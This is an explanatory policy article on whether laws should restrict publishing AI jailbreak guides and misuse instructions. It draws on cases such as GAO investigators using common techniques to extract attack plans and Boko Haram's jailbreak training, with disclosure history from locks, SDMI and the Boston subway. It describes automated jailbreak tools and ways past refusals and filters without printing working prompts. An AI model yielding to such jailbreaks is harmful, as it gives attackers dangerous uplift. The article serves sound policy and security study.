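# Regulating jailbreak guides and misuse instructions for AI systems

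## What a jailbreak guide is and where a rule could bite

A jailbreak guide is a publication that tells readers how to get past the protections on an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It can be anything from a research paper that describes a weakness in general terms to a forum post with a prompt ready to paste. Misuse instructions are directions for using an AI system to commit a particular harm, such as making images of child sexual abuse, whether or not that requires getting past a protection. Some countries already restrict other dangerous know-how. Whether they should also restrict these publications depends on the type of publication and on which act the rule would forbid.

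### Safeguards

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text. A model that can help a programmer fix a software flaw can often help an intruder find one, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

Refusal training is the safeguard that users meet most often. The developer trains the model further until it declines certain requests, so this protection is part of the model itself. Filters, which engineers call classifiers, are smaller, separate AI systems that read the conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look harmful. In account monitoring, the developer later searches its records for patterns of misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,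 describes using all of these together. The reasoning is that each safeguard sometimes fails, but a person who wants dangerous help has to defeat all of them.

A filter that blocks only plainly harmful requests will miss cleverly worded ones, but a wider filter also blocks legitimate work. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider filter and blocked many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Harmful and legitimate security requests often look alike, because whether breaking into a network is a crime depends on who authorised it, and the wording of a request rarely shows that.

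### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its developer's safeguards were meant to block. The user needs no access to the company's computers and often no programming skill. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reviews earlier research and gives two explanations of why jailbreaks work. A prompt can make the model's trained ability to carry out tasks conflict with its training to refuse, and refusal training may not carry over to every field in which the model is capable.

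A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which only get a model to answer questions inside the safety margin. The company says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. By the end of June 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. The company has a commercial interest in calling jailbreaks of its own product minor, and outsiders do not always accept the label.

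Researchers and developers sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not count because it had not bypassed the model's classifiers. A statute that used the word "jailbreak" would have to settle such disputes. A prompt that gets past refusal training but would not have got past a filter is a jailbreak under the broad definition above, but perhaps not under the developer's.

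How far a jailbreak reaches is separate from its uplift, which is what a person can do with the jailbroken model that they could not do with the tools already available to them. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today gives no uplift, because every security scanner already detects it. The danger of a published jailbreak can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if no one withdraws it. The danger can also rise if the same method turns out to work on a more capable model.

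### A ladder of publications

Publications about jailbreaks differ in how much work they leave to the reader.

| Publication | What the reader gets | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| News that a jailbreak exists | The knowledge that someone got past a given model's safeguards | Find the method |
| Description of a class of weakness | The general approach and the reason it works | Find wording that works on a particular model |
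| Working prompt | Text ready to paste | Know what to ask for, and judge the answer |
| Automated tool | Software that writes and tries out jailbreaks | Run the software and pay for access to the target model |
| Paid service | A model whose safeguards someone else has already removed or bypassed | Pay |
| Misuse instructions | Directions for one particular harm | Carry them out |

Many researchers publish the general technique but not the exact prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the general framings that succeeded against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but withholds the prompts themselves. The author's stated reason is that the exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research. Other researchers can request the full material. The author did not notify the three companies before publication, reasoning that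 the framings were already widely known.

Scholars sometimes need to reproduce a jailbreak's text. *Blind Compliance* (2026) does so because its argument is a close reading of a well-known jailbreak, which it compares with coercive control, the pattern of domination that researchers describe in abusive relationships. Before including the text, the researchers concluded that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts and that the paper would help security researchers more than attackers. This was their own judgement, and they did not measure the effects. The claim about circulation has better support, since research cited in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

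With automated tools, the reader no longer needs to be good at wording prompts. In one design, one model writes jailbreak prompts for another and uses the failures to write new ones, with no person involved. Another tool, which generates variations on existing prompts, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when the original prompts were weak. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of how well such tools work against the filters on current models. But it does show that mediocre prompts can become dangerous once someone publishes the software to improve them.

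The trade in abuse images involves both paid services and misuse instructions. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who adapt ordinary image models to produce such material and sell the results to other offenders at a large profit. It also describes two guides that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse images online, found in 2023. One explained how to produce the images with a mainstream image model, and the other how to build new models from existing abuse images. Neither kind of guide has to contain a jailbreak. Someone who builds a model for this purpose has no safeguards to bypass, so a rule limited to bypassing safeguards would not cover the guide that taught them how to build it.

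The rungs measure how convenient a guide is to use, which does not always match how much harm it can do. A general description of a universal jailbreak may do more damage than a ready-made prompt that only gets a model to swear.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Proposals for handling jailbreaks often borrow from computer security, where researchers have long argued over when to publish software flaws, but the comparison holds only in part. A software bug is usually a specific mistake in a specific place in the code. Once the vendor releases a fix, the published details are a risk only to users who have not installed it.

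A jailbreak is often a paragraph of ordinary prose. Nobody can trace it to a faulty line in the model, and a fix may block one wording but leave the underlying weakness. Repairs can still be quick and effective. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But that figure applies only to the reported technique, and the filter also flags harmless requests in everyday coding more often. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Its draft rating scale includes jailbreaks with no near-term remedy, because they exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to correct.

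Some critics doubt that a developer can always fix a weakness without making the model less useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the argument that the Amazon prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that removing the capability would leave the model worse at fixing bugs. The evidence on the new filter doesn't fully support this argument, since the filter left the model's abilities in place, but the extra false alarms give it some support.

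Open-weight models make the comparison weaker still. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot restore them. If someone publishes a jailbreak for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change the filter for every user that afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but the old copies still work, and so does the guide to unlocking them. According to the newsletter Control Plane, the best open models are only a handful of months behind those of the leading laboratories. If that is right, restricting jailbreak guides for hosted models gives at most a few months' protection against readers with the hardware and skill to modify an open model.

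### Where a rule can apply

Several acts by different people come between the first draft of a jailbreak and the harm someone does with it, and a legislature can regulate any of those acts.

- Writing. A ban here would catch a person who composes a jailbreak and shows it to nobody. It would also catch security researchers, and the developer's own testers, unless the statute exempted them.
- Possessing. An offence of possession reaches readers as well as authors. UK law has one for manuals on child sexual abuse.
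- Publishing. The rule would fall on whoever puts the text before the public, whether that is the author, a journal or a newspaper.
- Hosting. Forums and code repositories could face a duty to take guides down, or their administrators could face prosecution for running a site with a criminal purpose.
- Selling. A rule could cover paid tools and services, or the sale of accounts, and leave free publication alone.
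- Using. The law could punish the person who jailbreaks a model, either for the jailbreak itself or for the crime that follows.
- The developer's own duties. A statute could require the company to test its safeguards, watch for misuse and repair what it learns about.

Existing law applies most clearly to the use of a jailbreak. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes that people commit with AI systems, treats the user who jailbreaks a model to commit an offence as the simple case, because that person performs the act with criminal intent and ordinary criminal law applies. It is less clear whether the jailbreak is itself an offence when no other crime follows. Kilovaty (2024) argued in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that some ways of manipulating a model by prompt may already violate US federal law.

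A rule aimed at one party can also affect how much responsibility falls on another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that a developer whose model a criminal has jailbroken can cite its safeguards as evidence that it never intended the crime. The jailbreak may also give the developer a defence in a product liability suit, because the injured person must show that nobody substantially altered the product after it went on sale. A legislature that wants developers to answer for weak safeguards may therefore have to put that duty in statute, since the general law tends to move responsibility towards the user.

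### Whether any country forbids publishing jailbreaks

No country is known to have a law specifically against publishing jailbreaks, but there is too much legislation to be sure. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025 alone, of which almost 150 became law. At the federal level, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups bills on deepfakes, fraud and impersonation under civil liberties and consumer protection. None of the bills under that heading in August 2026 concerned jailbreak guides, but the firm describes its list as selective. Several laws and bills do address closely related subjects in different ways.

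China has the broadest proposal, a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law (*网络犯罪防治法*, 2026) from the Ministry of Public Security. Article 24 would prohibit discovering, collecting or publishing security vulnerabilities in network products in breach of state rules. Article 23 would prohibit training people whom the trainer knows to be committing crimes online. Breaching either article could bring a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to ten times the illegal gains where these are larger, and in serious cases up to 15 days' detention. The draft doesn't mention jailbreaks, and the authorities would have broad room to decide whether a weakness in a chatbot's refusals is a "vulnerability in a network product". Article 14 would let provincial police and other departments add anything that serves to evade regulation to a list of forbidden tools. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds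 Digital Iron Curtain*, criticises the draft for outlawing tools by their function rather than the user's intent. NPC Observer's page tracking the draft, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists it as not yet enacted.

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits disabling the mechanisms by which humans supervise and control AI systems. It also prohibits abusing research or testing to break the law. These prohibitions took effect on March 1, 2026 (LuatVietnam, *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026*). A prosecutor might try to bring a jailbreak under the first prohibition, but a person who only describes how to disable the controls has not obviously disabled them.

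The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) deals with queries that circumvent "technical, contractual, or other access controls", which sounds close to a ban on jailbreaking, but it applies only where the purpose is to copy an American model's abilities into another model. The bill is directed at foreign entities and those who sell them accounts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. The UK comes closest to a ban on misuse instructions. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends an existing offence to guides for making abuse images with AI.

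Other governments have sought to regulate the developers. Article 42 of the Chinese draft would require AI companies to detect and block criminal use, keep records and report to the police. Australia announced enforceable safety duties in November 2026 and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A US bill would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

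### Four positions

No legislature has settled how to regulate jailbreak guides, so four positions remain open. Some people want penalties for circulating the most usable guides, as the law already provides for some other dangerous know-how. Others would leave publication free, arguing that open knowledge of a weakness helps defenders more than attackers. A third group would have whoever finds a weakness tell the developer privately and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay. A fourth would leave the guides unregulated and direct the law at people who use jailbreaks to do harm, people who sell them, and developers who neglect their safeguards.

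## The case for restricting publication

The argument for legal limits starts with the fact that a capable model can guide someone without expertise through steps that a written manual leaves out. A published jailbreak offers this help to every reader at once, possibly before the developer can respond, and some of the resulting harm would be permanent. Restrictions would also have precedents in laws against some kinds of instruction in crime. US law, for example, punishes teaching bomb-making to further a violent crime.

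The kind of ban a legislature wants determines how much of the case for restricting publication it has to accept. An intent ban would punish people who publish a jailbreak guide intending it to lead to a crime. A weapons ban would forbid publishing working jailbreaks that get AI systems to help with mass-casualty weapons, whatever the publisher's intent. A general ban would forbid publishing any jailbreak.

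### What a model adds to a manual

A manual requires certain skills and cannot answer questions from a reader who gets stuck. According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, suggested in an annual report that a suitable chatbot could replace downloaded instructions, make complex ones easier to follow and stand in for a specialist contact. But he expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups.

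Stronger evidence comes from spring 2026, when investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks. Two of the four gave information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb. The other two gave plans for attacks on the electricity grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but each platform turned it into a viable plan in under 12 hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months. The time would vary with the user's experience, and the tests did not compare novices working with and without a model.

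Hall noted that an attacker would need more than a plan to use biological or chemical weapons, including prior expertise and access to a laboratory or equipment. The first International AI Safety Report, written by almost 100 experts, found that new models could produce step-by-step guides to making pathogens and toxins, but that their practical use to novices was uncertain. Models have improved a great deal since the report came out in early 2025.

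### Boko Haram's training in jailbreaking

Evidence that attackers learn to jailbreak comes from northeast Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Many outlets have reported the findings, but all rely on this one study.

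HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives repeatedly trained commanders of the faction aligned with Islamic State between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one of the sessions. The trainers provided laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. Members of the rival faction said they had received AI training through other jihadist contacts. Both factions set up AI units to query the models and pass the answers to commanders. ASIS International puts each unit at between five and 20 people. When a model refused, users could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington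 Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

Juelich's interviews with former fighters weaken Hall's earlier view that terrorist use of AI was "purely theoretical". The interviews rely on the fighters' recollections, however, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. She also did not test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

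They are much weaker evidence for a ban on publication. The commanders learned in person, through the same networks that had long passed on weapons and drone skills, and HSToday does not trace the trainers' methods to published guides. A ban might have slowed the trainers down if they had picked up their methods from public forums, but it would have made no difference if they had worked the methods out themselves.

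### How quickly a published jailbreak can do harm

Publishing a universal jailbreak makes it available to every reader with an account, whereas a secret one is available only to its finder. If it also works on other companies' models, their users can exploit it too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) call it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, because criminals could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer repairs the model. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

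The GAO tests suggest that this could take an attacker less than 12 hours, so a developer who first hears of the jailbreak on social media may already be too late. Some developers are also slow to act on private warnings. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He enclosed redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automatic reply.

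Patching a jailbreak blocks further requests that rely on it, but people keep what they have already copied. This matters most for mass-casualty weapons, because prosecuting those responsible cannot undo a pandemic. Some former Boko Haram members were open to using such weapons, though the group's use of AI had remained conventional.

The weak point in this part of the argument is that so much jailbreak material is already public, and a ban on new guides would leave the old ones in circulation. One of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Safeguards also fail often. In a pilot test reported in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism.

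### Whether opening a route is like supplying a recipe

Unlike a bomb manual, a jailbreak guide does not itself contain the dangerous information. The reader still has to get it from the model, which gives the developer a chance to notice them and close the account.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the extra step took GAO's investigators less than a day. A universal jailbreak also helps with more subjects than a manual for one device, and its user can ask the model follow-up questions. Legislators have banned means of access before. US copyright law, for example, prohibits supplying tools that break digital locks, even though the tools contain no films or music.

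This reply works only for some guides. The same guide might get weapons advice from one model and only crude jokes from another. A guide to a hosted model also loses its value once the developer blocks the method, whereas an accurate bomb manual will still be dangerous in 30 years. Guides to open-weight models do not expire in this way. The comparison with a manual is therefore closest for a guide that gets weapons help from a current model and, if that model is hosted, only until the developer blocks the method.

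### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working jailbreak prompt fits this description. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. An explanation of why a whole class of safeguards fails would be an example.

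An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has many options and benefits from learning which work best. This is a partial reply to the objection that simple techniques already circulate. A list of the old techniques that still defeat the newest model would save an attacker a long search, even though every item was public. But a newspaper report or a safety warning can do the same, and few people would want to prosecute the people who write them.

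Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull but which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He did not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and said that anyone drawing policy conclusions would first have to do so.

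### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists had to weigh the harms and benefits of publishing two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. The two groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

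The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals held the papers back (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*).

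The board reversed its position on March 30, 2012, after the scientists revised their papers and supplied more data. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. It also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The minority believed Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately and its benefits would be slow to arrive.

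Ken Berns, a member of the board, also gave a practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said redaction was unworkable because there was no good international system for passing the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012, after a delay of more than four months. Fouchier's took longer, partly because the Dutch government used export-control law to stop him from submitting the revised version, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported in April. *Science* published it later that year in an issue devoted to H5N1, which the blog Emptywheel noted was free to read. By then, the methods the board had first wanted to withhold were public.

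Both sides of the jailbreak debate can use this history. The journals waited without any legal order, and even the board's majority wanted to keep out further details that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and airborne. But 18 experts who read the same manuscript split two to one over whether it was dangerous, and a court applying a criminal statute would face similar disagreements. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* also records Fouchier's argument that terrorists had much easier options than his virus. Critics of a jailbreak ban can make the same argument about uplift.

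Berns's problem should be easier to solve for jailbreaks, because the people who can repair a hosted model work for the company that runs it, whereas health officials in many countries might have needed the H5N1 details. But after 2012, the US government concentrated on reviewing risky experiments before funding them. That remedy does not carry over to jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can look for them without a grant.

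### Which ban the argument supports

A ban that depends on the publisher's intent has the closest precedent, in the US law on bomb-making, and would pose little threat to researchers. It would cover a trainer who posted a guide for an armed group, but not someone who posted a universal jailbreak to show off, even though that post could be just as useful to a terrorist. Hall favoured a related approach, liability for AI tools designed specifically to aid terrorism, but he expected it to be very hard to prove what a chatbot was designed for. At the time, he saw no basis for new legislation without evidence that existing law was inadequate.

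A weapons ban fits the argument best, because it covers the harms that nobody can reverse and does not depend on the author's motives. As a general principle, the NSABB similarly supported unrestricted communication of research except where someone could directly misuse it to pose a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or where no possible benefit could justify the risk. But the board was giving advice, whereas a statute would make it a crime to publish against a similar judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an agreement rather than a ban. Researchers would agree to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

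None of these people or bodies argues for a general ban, though China's draft cybercrime law could come close to one if officials read it broadly. The argument from irreversible harm does little to support a general ban, because many jailbreaks unlock nothing worse than rude language. A ban would also threaten researchers in Barton-Cooper's position, who report a dangerous flaw, hear nothing back and may see publication as the only way to force a fix.

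## The case for leaving publication free

Opponents of restriction argue that attackers find weaknesses anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps users and defenders ignorant. They also say that public embarrassment pushes companies to fix flaws, and that the public is entitled to know how weak a safeguard is. Security researchers developed these arguments long before chatbots to defend full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for a fix.

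### Why secrecy can leave flaws unfixed

The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the case for publishing software flaws in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He thought the case for secrecy rested on two false assumptions: that attackers can't find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of. He argued that because a flaw mostly harms customers, the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts only when publicity makes that problem worse.

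Schneier supported this with history. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, and vendors called it "theoretical". Vendors started fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published everything. This is one participant's account, without figures, but the automatic reply that Barton-Cooper got from SpaceXAI fits its description of vendors ignoring private reports.

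Schneier also argued that people can't assess their own risk if they don't know about the flaws. The same applies to AI safeguards. A school choosing a chatbot has little evidence beyond the developer's word that the safeguards work, unless outsiders can publish what they find.

Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, became a main outlet for full disclosure. Vendors objected that intruders could read each post at the same time as system administrators. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) saw this as Microsoft leading a campaign to restrict the flow of information. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2011) wrote that the two sides had since reached an uneasy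 truce, which he thought was breaking down.

Some supporters of full disclosure admit that it has a drawback. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* concedes that it helps unskilled attackers, because new tools let them exploit a published flaw within hours or days instead of months. The firm argues that many vendors would otherwise hide their flaws and avoid paying for repairs. The drawback matters more for jailbreaks, since a reader can paste a working prompt without any tool.

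### The lock controversy of 1851

Locksmiths had the same argument in Victorian London. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith who had come for the Great Exhibition, declared that English locks were easy to pick. On July 22, in front of witnesses, he took 25 minutes to open a lock by Chubb, a leading maker, on the door of a strong-room in Westminster. He then accepted a challenge from Bramah, another famous firm, which had for years offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open the padlock in its shop window. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. Bramah paid him, but protested that nobody had watched him work.

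Some people worried that discussing defects in locks would teach dishonesty. Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, so it was honest owners who needed to be told. The book compares this to reports on how traders adulterated London's milk, which taught customers to be careful about tricks the milkmen already knew.

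Both firms responded with better locks. Chubb changed its mechanism to defeat the published method, although the treatise says a skilled person could still get in. Bramah fitted the beaten padlock with its latest improvements and renewed the challenge, according to Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*. Hobbs had his own new locks to promote, so he was not neutral.

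According to another passage in Price, an encyclopaedia had explained the method almost 20 years earlier. The writer thought it fortunate that so few people had noticed, but said Hobbs had since taught it to every lock-picker in England with the necessary tools and dexterity. If that is right, his demonstrations helped some attackers who did not already know the method. But the makers had apparently left the weakness in place all that time, until Hobbs embarrassed them in public.

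### The threats against Edward Felten's team

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group set up to control the copying of digital music, invited the public to break its proposed protections. These included watermarks, which are patterns hidden in a recording that a player reads to determine what copying to allow. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded, and an academic workshop accepted the team's paper for April 2001. On March 31 Felten sent the paper to the head of Verance, the company that made one of the watermarks.

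Verance sent a threatening letter within a week, and SDMI and the Recording Industry Association of America sent another on April 9. In the second, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) pointed out that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use. He said that publication would breach the contest's terms and could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law against breaking digital locks. He urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. Copies of the letter went to the workshop's organisers and Princeton.

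The paper was already online by April 20, when the journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded a message that linked to both the paper and the letter (McCullagh, 2001, *SDMI demands Princeton prof "destroy" paper about vulnerability*). The team still withdrew from the workshop. Felten read a statement there on April 26, explaining that a lawsuit would be expensive and uncertain whatever its merits (Felten, 2001, *Reading Between the Lines*).

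In June the researchers sued, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case* says they wanted a federal court to declare that they could lawfully present the paper at a second conference in August. The record industry then promised not to sue over that conference, and the team presented its work there. The judge dismissed the case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the researchers decided not to appeal because the government and the industry had both said the DMCA was no threat to scientists. Felten would have preferred an enforceable ruling.

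The threats delayed the formal presentation by less than four months and did not keep the paper secret. They may have had more effect on other researchers. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, said in a declaration supporting the lawsuit that he had found severe flaws in an Intel system that protects the link between a computer and its screen. EFF reports that he would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared being arrested or sued. Ferguson was a witness for one side, and a single case can't show how many others kept quiet. But unpublished research is hard to count, so a law could suppress a lot of it without anyone noticing.

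### The Boston subway case

In spring 2008, students of Ronald Rivest, a prominent cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the Boston subway's fare system for a class project. They found that they could reprogram a paper CharlieTicket to hold up to $655.36. Three of them, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, then examined the plastic CharlieCard and arranged to speak at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, on August 10. They advertised the talk with a promise of free subway rides for life, which they later removed, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

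The fullest account is *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008), from MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The students first discussed the flaws with the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) about ten days before the talk. On August 4 they met a transit detective and an FBI agent, promised a confidential report, and left believing they had settled the matter. The authority sued on August 8, around the time the students delivered the report.

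The next day a federal judge ordered the students not to provide any information that would materially help someone to "circumvent or otherwise attack the security" of the fare system (Woodlock 2008, *Temporary Restraining Order*). They cancelled the talk, but the conference had already given the slides to everyone attending, and the MBTA had attached the confidential report to its public court filings. The students' lawyers wrote that the slides deliberately left out key details (EFF 2008, *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's "Motion to Modify Terms"*). The Tech found that the slides and the report together were enough to repeat the attack on the CharlieTicket, so the MBTA's lawsuit released more than the students had meant to.

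The order also kept the students out of a public argument about their own work. On August 12 the MBTA's general manager told the *Boston Globe* that the authority had dismissed or dealt with earlier claims about its cards and that he was confident it would do so again. Within a week the MBTA admitted to the court that the CharlieTicket was vulnerable and asked the judge to keep the students silent for five months while it fixed the problem.

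On August 19 a second judge, George O'Toole, refused the request and lifted the order. He found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, probably did not cover an academic talk. He therefore never had to decide the free-speech question, as Silverglate (2008) notes in *A legal setback for Charlie*. The MBTA dropped the case that October, according to Hackaday's *MBTA Drops Lawsuit Against MIT Subway Hackers*, and the two sides announced through EFF that they would improve the system together.

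The lawsuit therefore stopped one talk and drew attention to the flaws. But the publicity did not lead to a lasting repair either. In GBH's *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides* (2023), two high-school students describe how their group tested the system 15 years later. They had assumed the MBTA had fixed it, but the cards still stored their own balance, and the group worked out how to change it. One student suspected that few people had exploited the weakness because doing so was such a nuisance. This time the MBTA worked with the students instead of suing them.

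### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, who uses a pseudonym, is one of the best-known people publishing jailbreaks openly today. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on the morning of May 13, 2024. About four hours later, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past the model's safeguards and that anyone could paste into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. Pliny published the complete prompt, whereas the MIT students had held back the details a copycat would need.

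Pliny and a colleague, John V, explained their aims in Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*. They lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and open-source work on AI security. The programme's introduction describes them as refusing to "lobotomize" models for the sake of safety. These aims can conflict, because someone who publishes a jailbreak to improve security wants the developer to fix it, while someone who thinks safeguards damage the model may prefer that it keep working. Schneier's argument about incentives supports publishing only when the motive is to improve security.

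Companies have responded by patching their models and inviting attacks on them. OpenAI blocked the GPT-4o prompt, as Schneier would have predicted. Anthropic publicly challenged people to break its safeguards, but Pliny declined. Developers can also pay for reports through bug bounties, but some require secrecy, which someone committed to radical transparency could hardly accept.

A ban might have little effect on pseudonymous publishers like Pliny, whom prosecutors would first have to identify and who might live abroad. Felten and the MIT students were publicly known and had university positions and careers to protect, and they called off their talks under legal pressure even though they believed they had a right to give them. The law could therefore silence the researchers most willing to withhold dangerous details while others kept posting complete prompts.

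### Where the argument is weaker for AI

Full disclosure leads to a fix only if the vendor can make one and chooses to. Boston's fare system was still vulnerable after 15 years. Some jailbreaks, including those of open-weight models, cannot be fixed quickly. Publishing such a jailbreak may warn the public, but it also gives attackers a method that will keep working.

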